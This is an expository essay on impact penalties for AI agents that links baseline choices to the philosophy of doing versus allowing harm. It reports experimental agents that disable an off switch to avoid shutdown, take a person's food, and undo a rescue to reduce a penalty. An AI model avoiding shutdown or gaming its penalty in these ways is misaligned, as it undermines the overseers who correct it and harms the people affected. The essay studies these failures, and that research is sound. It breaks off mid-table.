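# Doing and Allowing Harm in Impact Penalties for AI Agents

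## What an impact penalty measures, and what doing and allowing harm mean

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's reward in proportion to how far the world departs from a standard of comparison, called the baseline. AI safety researchers proposed it to keep agents from doing damage that their instructions don't cover. Whoever chooses the baseline also decides which changes to attribute to the agent and which to other causes. Moral philosophers have studied a closely related problem under the name "doing and allowing harm". They ask whether bringing about a death differs morally from failing to prevent one, and how to tell the two apart.

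The usual introductory example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because the straight path is shorter and the reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot might then short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such accident in advance.

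This led to the idea of penalizing change in general. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because these disturb a status quo that may already reflect what people want. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, divide a reward into a part for the task, which is fairly easy to write, and a part for how to treat the rest of the environment, which is hard to write because it has to specify everything that should stay as it is. A penalty on large changes is a rough substitute for the second part.

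### The reward, the penalty and the weight between them

The research uses terms from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A state $s$ describes the world at one moment, such as where a robot stands and whether a vase is whole. At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, the world moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives a numerical reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The no-op is the action of doing nothing for one time step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the no-op the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

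With a penalty in place, the agent's total reward at each step is

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the actual state after the action and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference between the two into a number, and $\beta$ sets how much that number weighs against the task.

Suppose that finishing a task earns 50 points and each move loses 1, that walking around the vase takes two extra moves, and that breaking it adds 0.5 to $d$ once. The detour subtracts 2 points and breaking the vase subtracts $0.5\beta$, so the agent walks around the vase whenever $\beta$ is above 4. If the task is instead making an omelette, an example that Krakovna and colleagues discuss alongside the vase, and breaking the eggs also adds 0.5, the agent still cooks as long as $\beta$ is below 100. With any $\beta$ between 4 and 100, the agent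 therefore avoids breaking the vase but still breaks the eggs. A flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however large the reward.

So $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty without identifying which effects the designer intended. The method relies on intended effects bringing enough reward to outweigh the penalty, and on accidents not doing so. The designer also has to find the right value. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which they hid from the agent. A designer outside a toy environment has no such score. A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), used the highest weight at which the agent still completes its task, a rule that requires less knowledge.

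At the far end of the scale, the agent does nothing. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on training with penalties for rule violations, reports that a penalty without any task reward reduced task success to zero in every run, which it calls the inaction trap. The opposite danger is a task reward so large that it outweighs the penalty for any amount of damage. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses a formula of the same form as the one above, $U = u - \mu R$. To prevent this problem, it caps the task reward $u$ at a level that is not too hard to reach and leaves the penalty $R$ uncapped.

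### Four baselines

Three baselines are standard in this research. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began, $s'_t = s_0$. The initial inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had taken only no-ops since the start; Krakovna and colleagues write it $s_t^{(0)}$. The stepwise inaction baseline, $s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the world as it would be now if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but a no-op in place of its latest one.

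Armstrong and Levinstein used a fourth baseline, the world in which nobody ever turned the agent on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined sending the start signal through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, that had a tiny chance of blocking it. They could then compare what to expect if the signal gets through with what to expect if it does not. Lindner and colleagues point out that this baseline differs slightly from a long run of no-ops, because a machine that does nothing can still affect its surroundings just by being there. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to reduce that effect by sealing the machine in a box so that people could not see whether it was active.

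An example shows how the four differ. A new robot starts tidying an office at 9:00. At 9:30, a clerk drinks the coffee on the desk. The robot moves a chair at 9:45, and its last action before 10:00 is to pick up a newspaper. The clerk has also lost ten minutes of work by staring at the robot.

| Baseline | Compares the actual state with | What counts as a difference at ten o'clock |
|---|---|---|
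| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Coffee, chair, newspaper, lost work |
| Initial inaction | The world now, had the agent done nothing since the start | Chair, newspaper |
| Stepwise inaction | The world now, had the agent done nothing in place of its latest action | Newspaper |
| Never deployed | The world now, had nobody turned the agent on | Chair, newspaper, lost work |

(The second row supposes that the clerk would have stared at a motionless robot just as long.)

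The clerk's coffee illustrates the problem with the penalty in the first row. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent with this penalty would resist every source of change, including other people's actions, a fault that later work calls interference. The chair shows how initial inaction and stepwise inaction differ. Under initial inaction, the moved chair counts at every step until the robot puts it back, which gives the agent a reason for offsetting, or undoing its own effects. Under stepwise inaction, it counts once, when the robot moves it, and then becomes part of the baseline.

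Researchers have not settled on one of these baselines. Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), reported in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that most regarded the stepwise version as the best available, but she described a fundamental problem with it. Her 2020 paper with colleagues recommends initial inaction. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) nevertheless adopts the stepwise version because it penalizes each action only once and never penalizes doing nothing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use the no-agent world's value to people as a reference value and call an agent's performance detrimental if it falls below that. A robot that knocks over a vase meets this definition, but they add that this is hardly a catastrophe, and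 they define a second, much lower reference value to measure how bad things get.

Vika says explicitly that the baseline represents what happens by default and is meant to filter out effects the agent did not cause. None of the four baselines describes how the world ought to go.

### Effects that arrive late

The stepwise baseline needs a repair because it misses delayed harm. Suppose the agent drops a vase from the top of a tall building. One step later, the vase is in mid-air in the actual state and still in the agent's grip in the baseline state, where the agent did nothing. It is intact in both. By the time the vase hits the pavement, the baseline branches off from a state in which the vase was already falling, and doing nothing from there leads to the same smash. The actual and baseline states match, so the penalty for the breakage is zero.

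Inaction rollouts fix this problem by predicting what happens if the agent does nothing from a given state on. Right after the agent lets go of the vase, the designer's program runs one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state. The vase breaks in the first and stays whole in the second. The program then penalizes the act of letting go based on the difference between the two predicted futures.

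The designer must also choose how far ahead to compare the two futures. In an earlier version, Turner and colleagues compared them at a single later moment, which is simple to compute but misses anything that happens afterward. Krakovna and colleagues instead used a weighted average over all later steps, with each step counting a little less than the one before. Both versions need a model that can predict what would happen if the agent did nothing, and Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect one.

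### Turning a difference into a number

The deviation measure $d$ still needs a definition. An obvious candidate is how hard it would be to get from the actual state back to the baseline state. If there is no way back, this measure takes its maximum value of 1, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. The penalty then gives an agent that has to break one vase no reason to avoid breaking more.

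Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, looks instead at all the states the agent could still get to. Let $R(x; y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. In between, it shrinks by a factor $\gamma_r$ for each step the trip requires (with $\gamma_r = 1$, only the chance of ever arriving matters). The measure is the average loss of reachability over the whole set of states $S$, relative to the baseline:

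$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Suppose the robot can stand in ten places in a room and the vase is either whole or broken, which makes twenty states. With the vase whole and $\gamma_r = 1$, the robot can reach all twenty. Once it breaks the vase, it can never again reach the ten states with a whole vase, so $d_{RR} = 10/20 = 0.5$, the figure in the arithmetic above. A second vase makes forty states. Breaking one vase then gives $d_{RR} = 0.5$ and breaking both gives 0.75, so the second breakage now adds to the penalty. Discounting also captures partial losses of reachability. If the robot can mend the vase in twenty steps and $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, each whole-vase state loses about 18 percent of its reachability instead of all of it.

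Even without a rollout, this measure would register part of the effect of dropping the vase, because a robot that cannot catch a falling vase can no longer reach states where the vase is whole once it lets go. Rollouts matter more when the agent could still reverse the effect but does not, for instance when it puts a vase on a moving belt that will carry it over an edge. At first the agent can still reach the whole-vase states, since it can take the vase off the belt. When recovery becomes impossible, it becomes impossible in the stepwise baseline too.

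Attainable utility, the main alternative, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals it might have had. Both measures count the agent's own options, so they capture harm to people only indirectly. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) calls such measures indexical for this reason. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) combines the two ideas in a metric that counts the goals humans can attain.

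The last choice is whether to penalize gains as well as losses. Relative reachability is a decrease-only measure, because the $\max(\cdot, 0)$ in the formula above discards every state that has become easier to reach than in the baseline. Attainable utility in its original form takes the absolute value of each difference, so it penalizes a robot that unlocks a storeroom for the new possibilities as it would for lost ones. These pairings are conventional, and either measure can take either form.

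A decrease-only rule looks closer to the ordinary idea of harm as making things worse. But it can give an agent a reason to disable its off switch. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in a small world where an off switch would end the run before the agent reached its goal. Under the initial inaction baseline, agents with decrease-only penalties disabled the switch, and agents with absolute penalties left it alone. This is probably because the agent gets switched off in the baseline and loses its options, so staying on counts only as a gain, which a decrease-only rule doesn't penalize. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that absolute penalties have a drawback too, since they can get in the way of changes people want.

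### Doing and allowing harm

Fiona Woollard, Frances Howard-Snyder and Charlotte Unruh, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, trace one influential way of drawing the philosophical distinction to the British philosopher Philippa Foot. On Foot's account a harm comes at the end of a sequence of events, and what matters is how the agent stands to that sequence. Someone who starts it, or keeps it going when it would otherwise have stopped, does harm. Someone who merely fails to stop it allows harm. (Foot also put enabling, the removal of a barrier that would have halted the sequence, on the allowing side.)

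Killing and letting die are the standard example of doing and allowing harm. A man who pushes a swimmer's head under water kills the swimmer, while a man who watches a stranger drown with a life preserver within reach lets the stranger die. The distinction does not depend on intention. A driver who runs someone over without noticing has still killed them, and a guardian who lets a child drown for the inheritance intends the death but only allows it. The distinction also does not always match the difference between moving and keeping still. In Foot's example, an actor who fails to turn up for a performance generally spoils it rather than allowing it to be spoiled.

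Many people hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Foot illustrated this with a judge who can prevent a riot that will kill five people only by framing and killing an innocent man. Most readers agree that the judge must not do this, even though five deaths are worse than one. Foot explained that people have negative rights not to be intruded on and positive rights to be helped, and that negative rights are generally stronger. The judge would violate one man's negative right in order to satisfy the positive rights of five others.

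Warren Quinn gave a deeper reason for this ranking. If others were permitted to kill a person whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, the balance of gains and losses would decide what happens to his body, and he would have no say. His body would in effect belong to the community. Howard-Snyder has objected that much the same reasoning could protect some other class of rights, so the argument does not single out negative rights. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, reject the ranking altogether.

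Foot's sequences are hard to program. A comparison with what would otherwise have happened is easier, and some philosophers have proposed using one to distinguish doing harm from allowing it. Alan Donagan's test is to imagine that the agent had not intervened in the course of nature. If the harm would still have happened, the agent allowed it; if not, the agent did it. A penalty with an inaction baseline makes nearly the same comparison. On the podcast AXRP, Krakovna described the inaction baseline as a world in which the agent does nothing, and said that any difference from that world counts as the agent's effect.

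Different versions of the philosophical test resemble different inaction baselines. In one version, we suppose that the agent had never existed or had not been present, which is close to Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline. In Donagan's, we suppose that the agent had not acted at the relevant moment, which is closer to stepwise inaction. The starting-state baseline matches neither version, because it compares the present with the past without separating the agent's contribution from anyone else's. If the robot with the box knocks over the vase, the vase is intact in all the inaction baselines, so the robot is penalized for breaking it. If a draught topples the vase while the robot is passing, the vase is broken in those baselines too, and the penalty is zero even when the robot could have caught it.

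## The vase and the sushi on conveyor belts: undoing a rescue and interfering with others

Under the starting-state baseline, a robot that lets a draught topple a vase receives the same penalty as if it had knocked the vase over itself, while under an inaction baseline it receives no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues built two small gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves from square to square, to test how such differences affect an agent's behaviour. Each contains a conveyor belt that carries an object one square to the right after every action the agent takes.

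Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, described the Sushi and Vase worlds as variants of a single layout. In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. In the Vase world, the belt carries a vase, which falls off the end and breaks. The agent earned a reward for taking the vase off the belt but not for taking the sushi. Krakovna designed the layout so that an agent without any penalty would behave correctly in both variants, so misbehavior can be traced to the penalty.

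### Taking the sushi off the belt

In the Sushi world, the agent's task is to reach a goal square, which earns it 50 points and ends the episode (one run of the simulation). It can go left and then down, which leaves the dish alone, or take an equally short route through the dish's square, which removes the dish from the belt. There is no penalty for moving, so both routes earn the same task reward.

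A penalty with the starting-state baseline does give the agent a reason to interfere. Suppose the agent can stand in ten places and the dish is either uneaten or eaten, which makes twenty states. At the start the agent can reach all twenty. Once the person has eaten, the agent can no longer reach the ten states with an uneaten dish, so relative reachability gives a deviation of 10/20 = 0.5. If the agent takes the dish off the belt, it can still reach all twenty states and the deviation is 0, so it takes the person's food.

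This is interference. The agent would receive the same penalty of 0.5 if it destroyed the sushi itself. In a 2021 AXRP interview, Krakovna gave the example of a person eating a sandwich. Once it is eaten, nobody can do anything else with it, so an agent rewarded for keeping options open has an incentive to take the sandwich away before the person eats it.

The initial inaction baseline fixes this problem. If the agent had done nothing since the start, the person would have eaten the sushi. If the agent lets this happen, the dish is gone in both the actual world and the baseline world, so the deviation is 0 and the agent gains nothing by saving it.

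Krakovna told AXRP that for a while she had only examples of interference and no definition. In 2020, she and her colleagues gave one for a method that adds a bonus for being able to complete possible future tasks. Under their definition, the bonus creates an incentive to interfere if some policy scores higher than the baseline policy (doing nothing, for instance) when the bonus is the only reward.

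Their simplest example has two states, which we can read as an uneaten dish, $x_0$, and an eaten one, $x_1$. If the agent does nothing, the world moves from $x_0$ to $x_1$ and can't return. The agent can also act to keep the world in $x_0$. Let $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ be the probabilities that the future task calls for $x_0$ or for $x_1$, and let the bonus shrink by a factor $\gamma$ for each step the agent would need to get there. Interference then pays whenever

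$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1).$$

The agent can reach $x_1$ (dish eaten) from $x_0$ (dish uneaten) in one step, but it can never reach $x_0$ from $x_1$. Holding on to the dish therefore keeps both future tasks possible with almost no loss of reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent does better by holding on to the dish unless the future task is at least a hundred times more likely to call for an eaten dish than an uneaten one.

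Krakovna and colleagues then changed the bonus so that the agent gets the full amount if it can do at least as well on the future task as it could have after following the baseline policy. They proved that in a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible outcome, no policy earns a larger bonus than doing nothing.

However, the proof allows ties. In the twenty-state example, an agent with the initial inaction baseline and a decrease-only measure gains ten states by taking the dish, but the measure doesn't count gains. The agent also loses nothing if it could still put the dish back and the measure doesn't count how long that would take. It then has no reason to take the person's food, but the penalty doesn't discourage it from doing so. An absolute measure would penalize it by 0.5 for taking the dish.

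Chance makes the comparison harder. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 percent of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90 percent. The agent can't work out which case it is in from an average over both, so it needs to know what would have happened on this occasion. In a simulation, a designer can find out by rerunning the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

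The starting-state baseline makes the agent responsible for preventing every loss, whoever causes it, and so removes the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Consequentialists also reject the distinction, but most of them would leave the sushi alone, because a hungry person's meal is a good result. The agent takes the dish because it is held responsible for everything that happens and its impact measure counts a meal as a loss. Correcting either of these errors would let the person eat. To correct the second, a designer would have to specify what people value, which impact penalties are meant to avoid requiring in full. An inaction baseline corrects the first. The distinction between doing and allowing therefore protects people from an agent that can't tell a meal from a breakage, a practical use that has little to do with Foot's or Quinn's reasons for the distinction.

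### Putting the vase back

In the Vase world, the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. The episode lasts 20 steps, and moving again does not reduce its score. The agent should take the vase off and then leave it where it is.

Suppose the weight $\beta$ on the penalty is 3, and count the vase as either safe (off the belt) or lost (on the belt and bound to break, or already broken). The deviation is 1 at each step where the vase's status differs from its status in the baseline. For the stepwise baseline, inaction rollouts predict whether the vase will end up safe or lost. The agent can take the vase off the belt with its first action.

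| What the agent does | Score under initial inaction | Score under stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 |
| Takes it off and keeps it safe | 50 − 60 = −10 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Takes it off and puts it back after two steps | 50 − 6 = 44 | 50 − 6 = 44 |

If the agent had done nothing since the start, the vase would have broken. Under initial inaction, a safe vase therefore counts as a deviation, with a penalty of 3 points on each of the 20 steps. If the agent puts the vase back after two steps, it is penalized for only those two, and it keeps the 50 points because it earned them at the moment of the rescue. So the agent rescues the vase, collects the reward and returns the vase to the belt to break, which is called offsetting.

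Changing the penalty weight $\beta$ doesn't help. Keeping the vase safe scores $50 - 20\beta$ and putting it back scores $50 - 2\beta$, so putting it back is better by $18\beta$ for any positive $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the scores are 30 and 48. Lowering the weight shrinks this advantage but never reverses it. A high weight can also prevent the rescue. If the agent had no way to return the vase, rescuing it at $\beta = 3$ would score −10 and doing nothing would score 0, so the agent would leave the vase on the belt.

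Under stepwise inaction, the agent loses 3 points when it takes the vase off the belt, because doing nothing would have let the vase break. At the next step, the baseline starts with the vase already safe, and doing nothing keeps it safe. The agent is penalized again only if it puts the vase back, when it loses another 3 points. Keeping the vase off the belt is now better by $\beta$. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced this baseline to prevent this kind of offsetting.

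Without the rollouts, the agent would compare only whether the vase is intact one step later. It is intact right after the agent takes it off the belt and right after the agent puts it back, so neither action would be penalized. Both plans would score 50, and the agent would have no reason to choose the better one.

Offsetting can happen because the baseline is what happens by default, which may be bad. Marklund and colleagues point out that research on side effects uses a baseline to measure impact and constrain behavior, rather than to judge how well an agent performs. In the Vase world, the vase breaks by default, so an agent that moves the world closer to the baseline makes things worse. In an early account, Krakovna attributed this "overcompensation" to a symmetrical distance measure, which counts saving a vase and breaking one as equally large changes.

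Longer tasks can make offsetting more harmful. Naiff and Goel note that other people may have made decisions based on a change by the time the agent reverses it. If a robot puts up a shelf and removes it a year later to get closer to its baseline, it also disturbs everything people have stored there since.

### What happened in the experiments

Krakovna and colleagues trained their agents with tabular Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state and corrects the estimates as it gains experience. The agents trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring at random less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. The scores are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds.

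Krakovna and colleagues tested 24 penalties, combining each of the three baselines with eight versions of the deviation measure. These versions were based on relative reachability, attainable utility, and unreachability, which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. They varied whether relative reachability and attainable utility penalized only decreases or all changes. They also compared discounted measures, which take travel time into account, with undiscounted ones, but left out undiscounted attainable utility because the learning did not converge.

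A score of 1 means the desired behavior, and 0 means interference or offsetting. Each penalty's score is its best result across eight values of $\beta$, so a 0 means that none of those values prevented the unwanted behavior.

| Penalty | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state, with relative reachability or attainable utility | 0 | Keeps the vase safe |
| Starting state, with unreachability | Does not interfere | Keeps the vase safe |
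| Initial inaction, with discounted unreachability or discounted relative reachability | Near 1 | 0 |
| Initial inaction, with undiscounted unreachability or undiscounted, decrease-only relative reachability | Near 1 | Keeps the vase safe |
| Stepwise inaction, with any measure | Near 1 | Keeps the vase safe |

(Under initial inaction, every absolute measure also led to offsetting. Discounted, decrease-only attainable utility avoided it some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues put down to problems with convergence.)

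The agent with no penalty did fairly well in both worlds, as Krakovna had intended. It probably scored 0.8 on Sushi because the two routes were tied and, with no penalty for taking the dish, it sometimes took it. The inaction baselines brought performance close to 1, even with decrease-only measures. So taking the dish probably carried a small penalty for those agents in the actual grid, unlike in the simplified example with twenty states.

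Unreachability passed the Sushi test under the starting-state baseline only because of how the grid works. Whatever the agent does, it can't get both itself and the sushi back to where they began, so the starting state is always unreachable. The penalty is therefore always at its maximum and doesn't affect which route the agent takes. The Alignment Forum post *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* says this measure avoids interference "arguably, for the wrong reason".

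The starting-state baseline both did well on Vase and usually failed on Sushi because it gives the agent an incentive to keep things from being lost. That incentive is right when the object is a vase that people want to save.

### Why some measures do not lead to offsetting

With the initial inaction baseline, the undiscounted, decrease-only version of relative reachability kept the vase safe. To see why, suppose the agent can stand in ten places and the vase is either whole or broken. In the baseline world the vase has already broken, but in the actual world the agent has saved it.

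From the baseline, the agent can reach only the ten states with a broken vase. From the actual world, it can also reach those ten, because it can always put the vase back on the belt and let it break. It has lost nothing relative to the baseline, so a measure that counts only losses and ignores travel time gives a deviation of 0. The agent therefore gets no penalty for the rescue that it could reduce by undoing the rescue.

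With discounting, the broken-vase states do become somewhat harder to reach. If it would take ten extra steps to put the vase back and wait for it to break, and $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, each of these states loses about 10 percent of its reachability. The average loss over all twenty states is then at most about 0.05. This penalty is small, but the agent incurs it on every remaining step unless it lets the vase break.

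An absolute measure also counts the ten whole-vase states, which the agent can reach only because it saved the vase. These states add 0.5 to the deviation on every step, even without discounting, so the agent has a much stronger incentive to put the vase back.

The Alignment Forum post describes the deviation measure as a filter for the properties of the baseline. Under the initial inaction baseline, a saved vase still counts as a departure from the default, but this measure ignores it, along with every other change the agent could reverse. A robot could move all the furniture in a house without penalty, provided it could move it back. Krakovna and colleagues therefore concluded that a penalty meant to cover reversible changes too must use the stepwise baseline.

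Krakovna had reported in her 2018 article that an agent using relative reachability, with the default outcome as the baseline, behaved correctly in both variants of the conveyor belt. The fuller experiment showed that this result depended on how relative reachability treated delays and gains.

### Later tests

Turner and colleagues separately ran their own set of gridworlds and also found interference under the starting-state baseline, offsetting under the initial inaction baseline, and neither under the stepwise baseline. According to the Alignment Forum post, the two studies differed only in a test with an off switch.

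Krakovna and colleagues returned to Sushi in 2020 to test their bonus for future tasks. This time the route that interfered with the dish was longer than the direct one, so an agent without any bonus always left the dish alone. With the bonus but no baseline, the agent interfered once per episode on average. With a baseline in which the agent had done nothing since the start, it never interfered. When they replaced the exact calculation with a small neural network, the averages were 0.64 without the baseline and 0.05 with it. The agents also no longer needed a perfect model of inaction. They estimated its results from their experience of the no-op action, and where they had none, they assumed nothing would change.

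The fix for interference is therefore the better supported of the two results, because it also holds for a second kind of penalty and, nearly always, for a learned approximation. The 2020 experiments did not include the vase on the belt, and the paper discusses offsetting only in theory. All of these tests used small grids, where the designers knew in advance which behavior they wanted and had a no-op to use as inaction. Designers of a kitchen robot would first have to decide what counts as doing nothing.

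### Changing the reward instead of the baseline

The agent in the Vase world can put the vase back without losing its reward, because the reward is for taking the vase off the belt. The designer wanted an unbroken vase. Lindner and colleagues see this as a general problem. Designers usually reward the moment when an agent completes a task, although the consequences are often the reason for doing it. They can't list every consequence, and any they leave out earns no reward to balance the penalty.

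Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a designer could keep the initial inaction baseline and reward the agent for every state in which the task is complete. In the example above, the agent would then earn points for each step on which the vase is off the belt. If the 50 points are spread over 20 steps, the agent gets a reward of 2.5 and a penalty of 3 per step, so it loses half a point each step and never rescues the vase. If the reward is 4 points per step, the agent gains 1 point each step after the penalty, so it scores 20 by keeping the vase safe throughout and only 2 by returning it after two steps. Putting the vase back is no longer the best plan in either case. But the designer has to set the reward for each step above the penalty for that step, or the agent will do nothing.

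Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this solution:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. An agent that earns points for every step of safety has a reason to hurry, and it may break something on the way to the vase.
- Some tasks have no state that marks them as complete, because the agent earns its reward bit by bit.
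- An agent that goes on earning rewards after completing its task has an incentive to avoid being switched off.

They don't consider the stepwise baseline a full solution either, because it also removes the incentive for desirable offsetting, such as closing a door after going through it. In 2021 they concluded that offsetting was still unsolved and called for a new baseline. Naiff and Goel's 2023 review still lists offsetting as a problem for the initial inaction baseline.

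### Offsetting built into the plan

The agent in the Vase world saves the vase and then, in a separate action, puts it back on the belt. Alexander Turner calls this ex post offsetting, or offsetting after the fact. He distinguishes it from ex ante offsetting, in which the agent arranges beforehand for its effects to be undone. For example, the agent might build a machine that, at the press of a button, takes the vase off the belt and later puts it back.

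The stepwise baseline can fail to prevent this. Suppose such a machine already stands next to the belt, and the agent gets its 50 points as soon as the vase comes off. When the agent presses the button, the vase ends up broken both in the rollout from the actual state and in the rollout from the baseline state, where the agent leaves the button alone. If the penalty depends only on how the vase ends up, pressing the button incurs no penalty and scores 50. Saving the vase by hand and keeping it safe scores 47, so the agent uses the machine.

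A rollout that compares all later steps would detect the short time the vase spends off the belt, but this difference may add very little to the penalty. Building the machine might also carry its own penalty.

A rule against any plan whose later parts cancel the effects of its earlier parts would forbid many ordinary plans. Turner also doubted that it is reasonable to penalize each part of a plan separately. He asked how an agent could ever build a self-driving car to take someone to work if every movement of the car counted against the agent. He was unsure how to resolve this, but suggested that designers might at least be able to limit the amount of ex ante offsetting.

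Naiff and Goel describe a similar problem for an agent that chooses a whole sequence of steps at once. The penalty then compares the outcome with inaction from the start of the sequence, as under the initial inaction baseline, so the agent can again lower its penalty by undoing its effects before the sequence ends. The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting in the Vase world partly because the agent chooses separately whether to rescue the vase and whether to put it back on the belt.

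### Saving someone and then undoing it

The returned vase also shows that it matters which version of the counterfactual test for doing harm we use. Suppose a man pulls a drowning swimmer out of a lake, collects a reward and then throws the swimmer back in. If he had never come to the lake, the swimmer would have drowned anyway. Under a test that compares everything he did with his absence, he therefore only allowed the death, a conclusion hardly anyone would accept.

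Donagan's test gives a better answer if we apply it to the throw. By then the swimmer was safe on the shore and would have stayed there if the man had done nothing, so the man killed him. Foot's account gives the same answer, because the throw starts a new sequence of events that ends in the death. The initial inaction baseline resembles applying Donagan's test from the start, while the stepwise inaction baseline resembles applying it to the throw, so only the stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for returning the vase.

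The stepwise baseline penalizes an agent only for what its current action changes. This gives the right result once the vase is safe, but it is less convincing when the agent has endangered something and could still remove the danger.

This baseline also gives the agent no reason to rescue anything. In the example with $\beta = 3$, the penalty for taking the vase off the belt is 3 points, the same as for putting a safe vase on it. The agent rescues the vase because the task reward is 50 points.

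Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, tested agents that are rewarded for reaching a goal but not for rescuing a trapped person. Their gridworlds are based on a Chinese story about Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent can free the person only by smashing the vat. In one version, the vat stands on the shortest path to the goal. An agent with only the task reward smashed it to get through, and so freed the person in 98.7 percent of episodes. When Tong and colleagues added a penalty with the stepwise baseline, the agent usually went around the vat, and it freed the person in only 0.3 percent of episodes.

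The first agent was only taking a shortcut. In another version, where the vat stood to one side, neither that agent nor the one with the penalty ever freed the person. Tong and colleagues then added a separate reward based on the agent's estimate of the other person's situation. With all three terms, the agent freed the person in at least 99.5 percent of episodes in every version that had someone to rescue, and it still left empty vats alone when it could.

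## A collision the agent could have prevented: is letting harm happen as bad as causing it?

An impact penalty with an inaction baseline gives an agent no reason to prevent harm that others cause. Designers of impact penalties know this and have defended it, most plainly in the case of an agent that stands by while a human driver causes a collision.

A reviewer of the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues asked how a designer should pick the baseline, and wrote that an autonomous car that does nothing gets nowhere and that doing nothing could be the worst choice in many settings. Krakovna and colleagues replied that the baseline, which for a car is sitting in the garage, is not meant to be a safe course of action or a good way to reach a goal. They granted that doing nothing can end badly, as in the collision, but they do not count the collision as a side effect of the agent's actions because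 the agent does not cause it. The published paper makes the same point in general terms.

This is hard to dispute as a point about words, since a side effect of an action has to be an effect of it. But Krakovna and colleagues also assume that an agent should depart from the default only to complete its task, and they call departing from it for any other purpose interference. By that definition, an agent that sounds a horn to prevent the collision interferes, just as an agent that takes away someone's sushi does. That assumption is about how an agent ought to behave, and the definition of a side effect can't justify it.

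### Shimi's question

Adam Shimi raised the issue in a comment on Vika's 2020 post, writing that the baseline is sometimes what should happen and sometimes what should not, such as the death of a pedestrian. Shimi suggested that an impact measure should perhaps assign a value to the baseline itself and penalize the agent for changing it only when the baseline is good. Vika replied that the baseline describes what happens by default. Designers usually need human input for each environment to specify what should happen, which impact measures are meant to avoid.

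Shimi was not satisfied, because killing someone by not acting feels different from not killing someone by not acting. Vika replied that impact measures don't make such judgments. She compared an agent that does nothing to one that was never deployed, which would not be responsible if someone died. She also thought Shimi's intuition came partly from the word "killing", which already implies responsibility, and asked whether the question would persist without it.

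We can say that someone died and that the agent could have prevented it by taking one step, and still ask whether the agent should have taken that step. The comparison with an undeployed agent leaves out the fact that the agent could have helped. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Bennett made this complaint about counterfactual tests in general. He thought that only a muddle could make someone who chose not to prevent a death seem to be in the same position as someone who does not exist and so has nothing to do with it.

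(Shimi's pedestrian was in the path of a car that the agent itself had set moving. Vika's comparison does not excuse that agent, because the car would not be moving if nobody had deployed it. It fits the bystander better.)

Alexander Turner asked how anyone would know what should happen. Shimi suggested comparing each possible next state with the current one, since a death is presumably a bigger change than a car braking. Turner liked this idea but said it gives an agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is running now, so letting someone switch it off would count as a large change.

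### Two broken vases

Two matched cases make the disagreement easier to examine. In the first, a robot takes the direct route across a room and knocks a vase off a shelf, though it could have avoided the vase with one extra step. In the second, a draught tips the vase and the robot stands still, though it could have caught the vase with one extra step. In both cases, the robot foresees that the vase will break.

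Suppose an extra step costs 1 point and the penalty depends only on how the vase ends up. If the vase's final condition differs from its condition in the baseline, the penalty is $\beta$, except that a decrease-only measure ignores a vase that the robot has saved. The robot then loses the following number of points:

| Baseline | Knocks the vase off | Lets it fall | Catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
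| Starting state | $\beta$ | $\beta$ | 1 |
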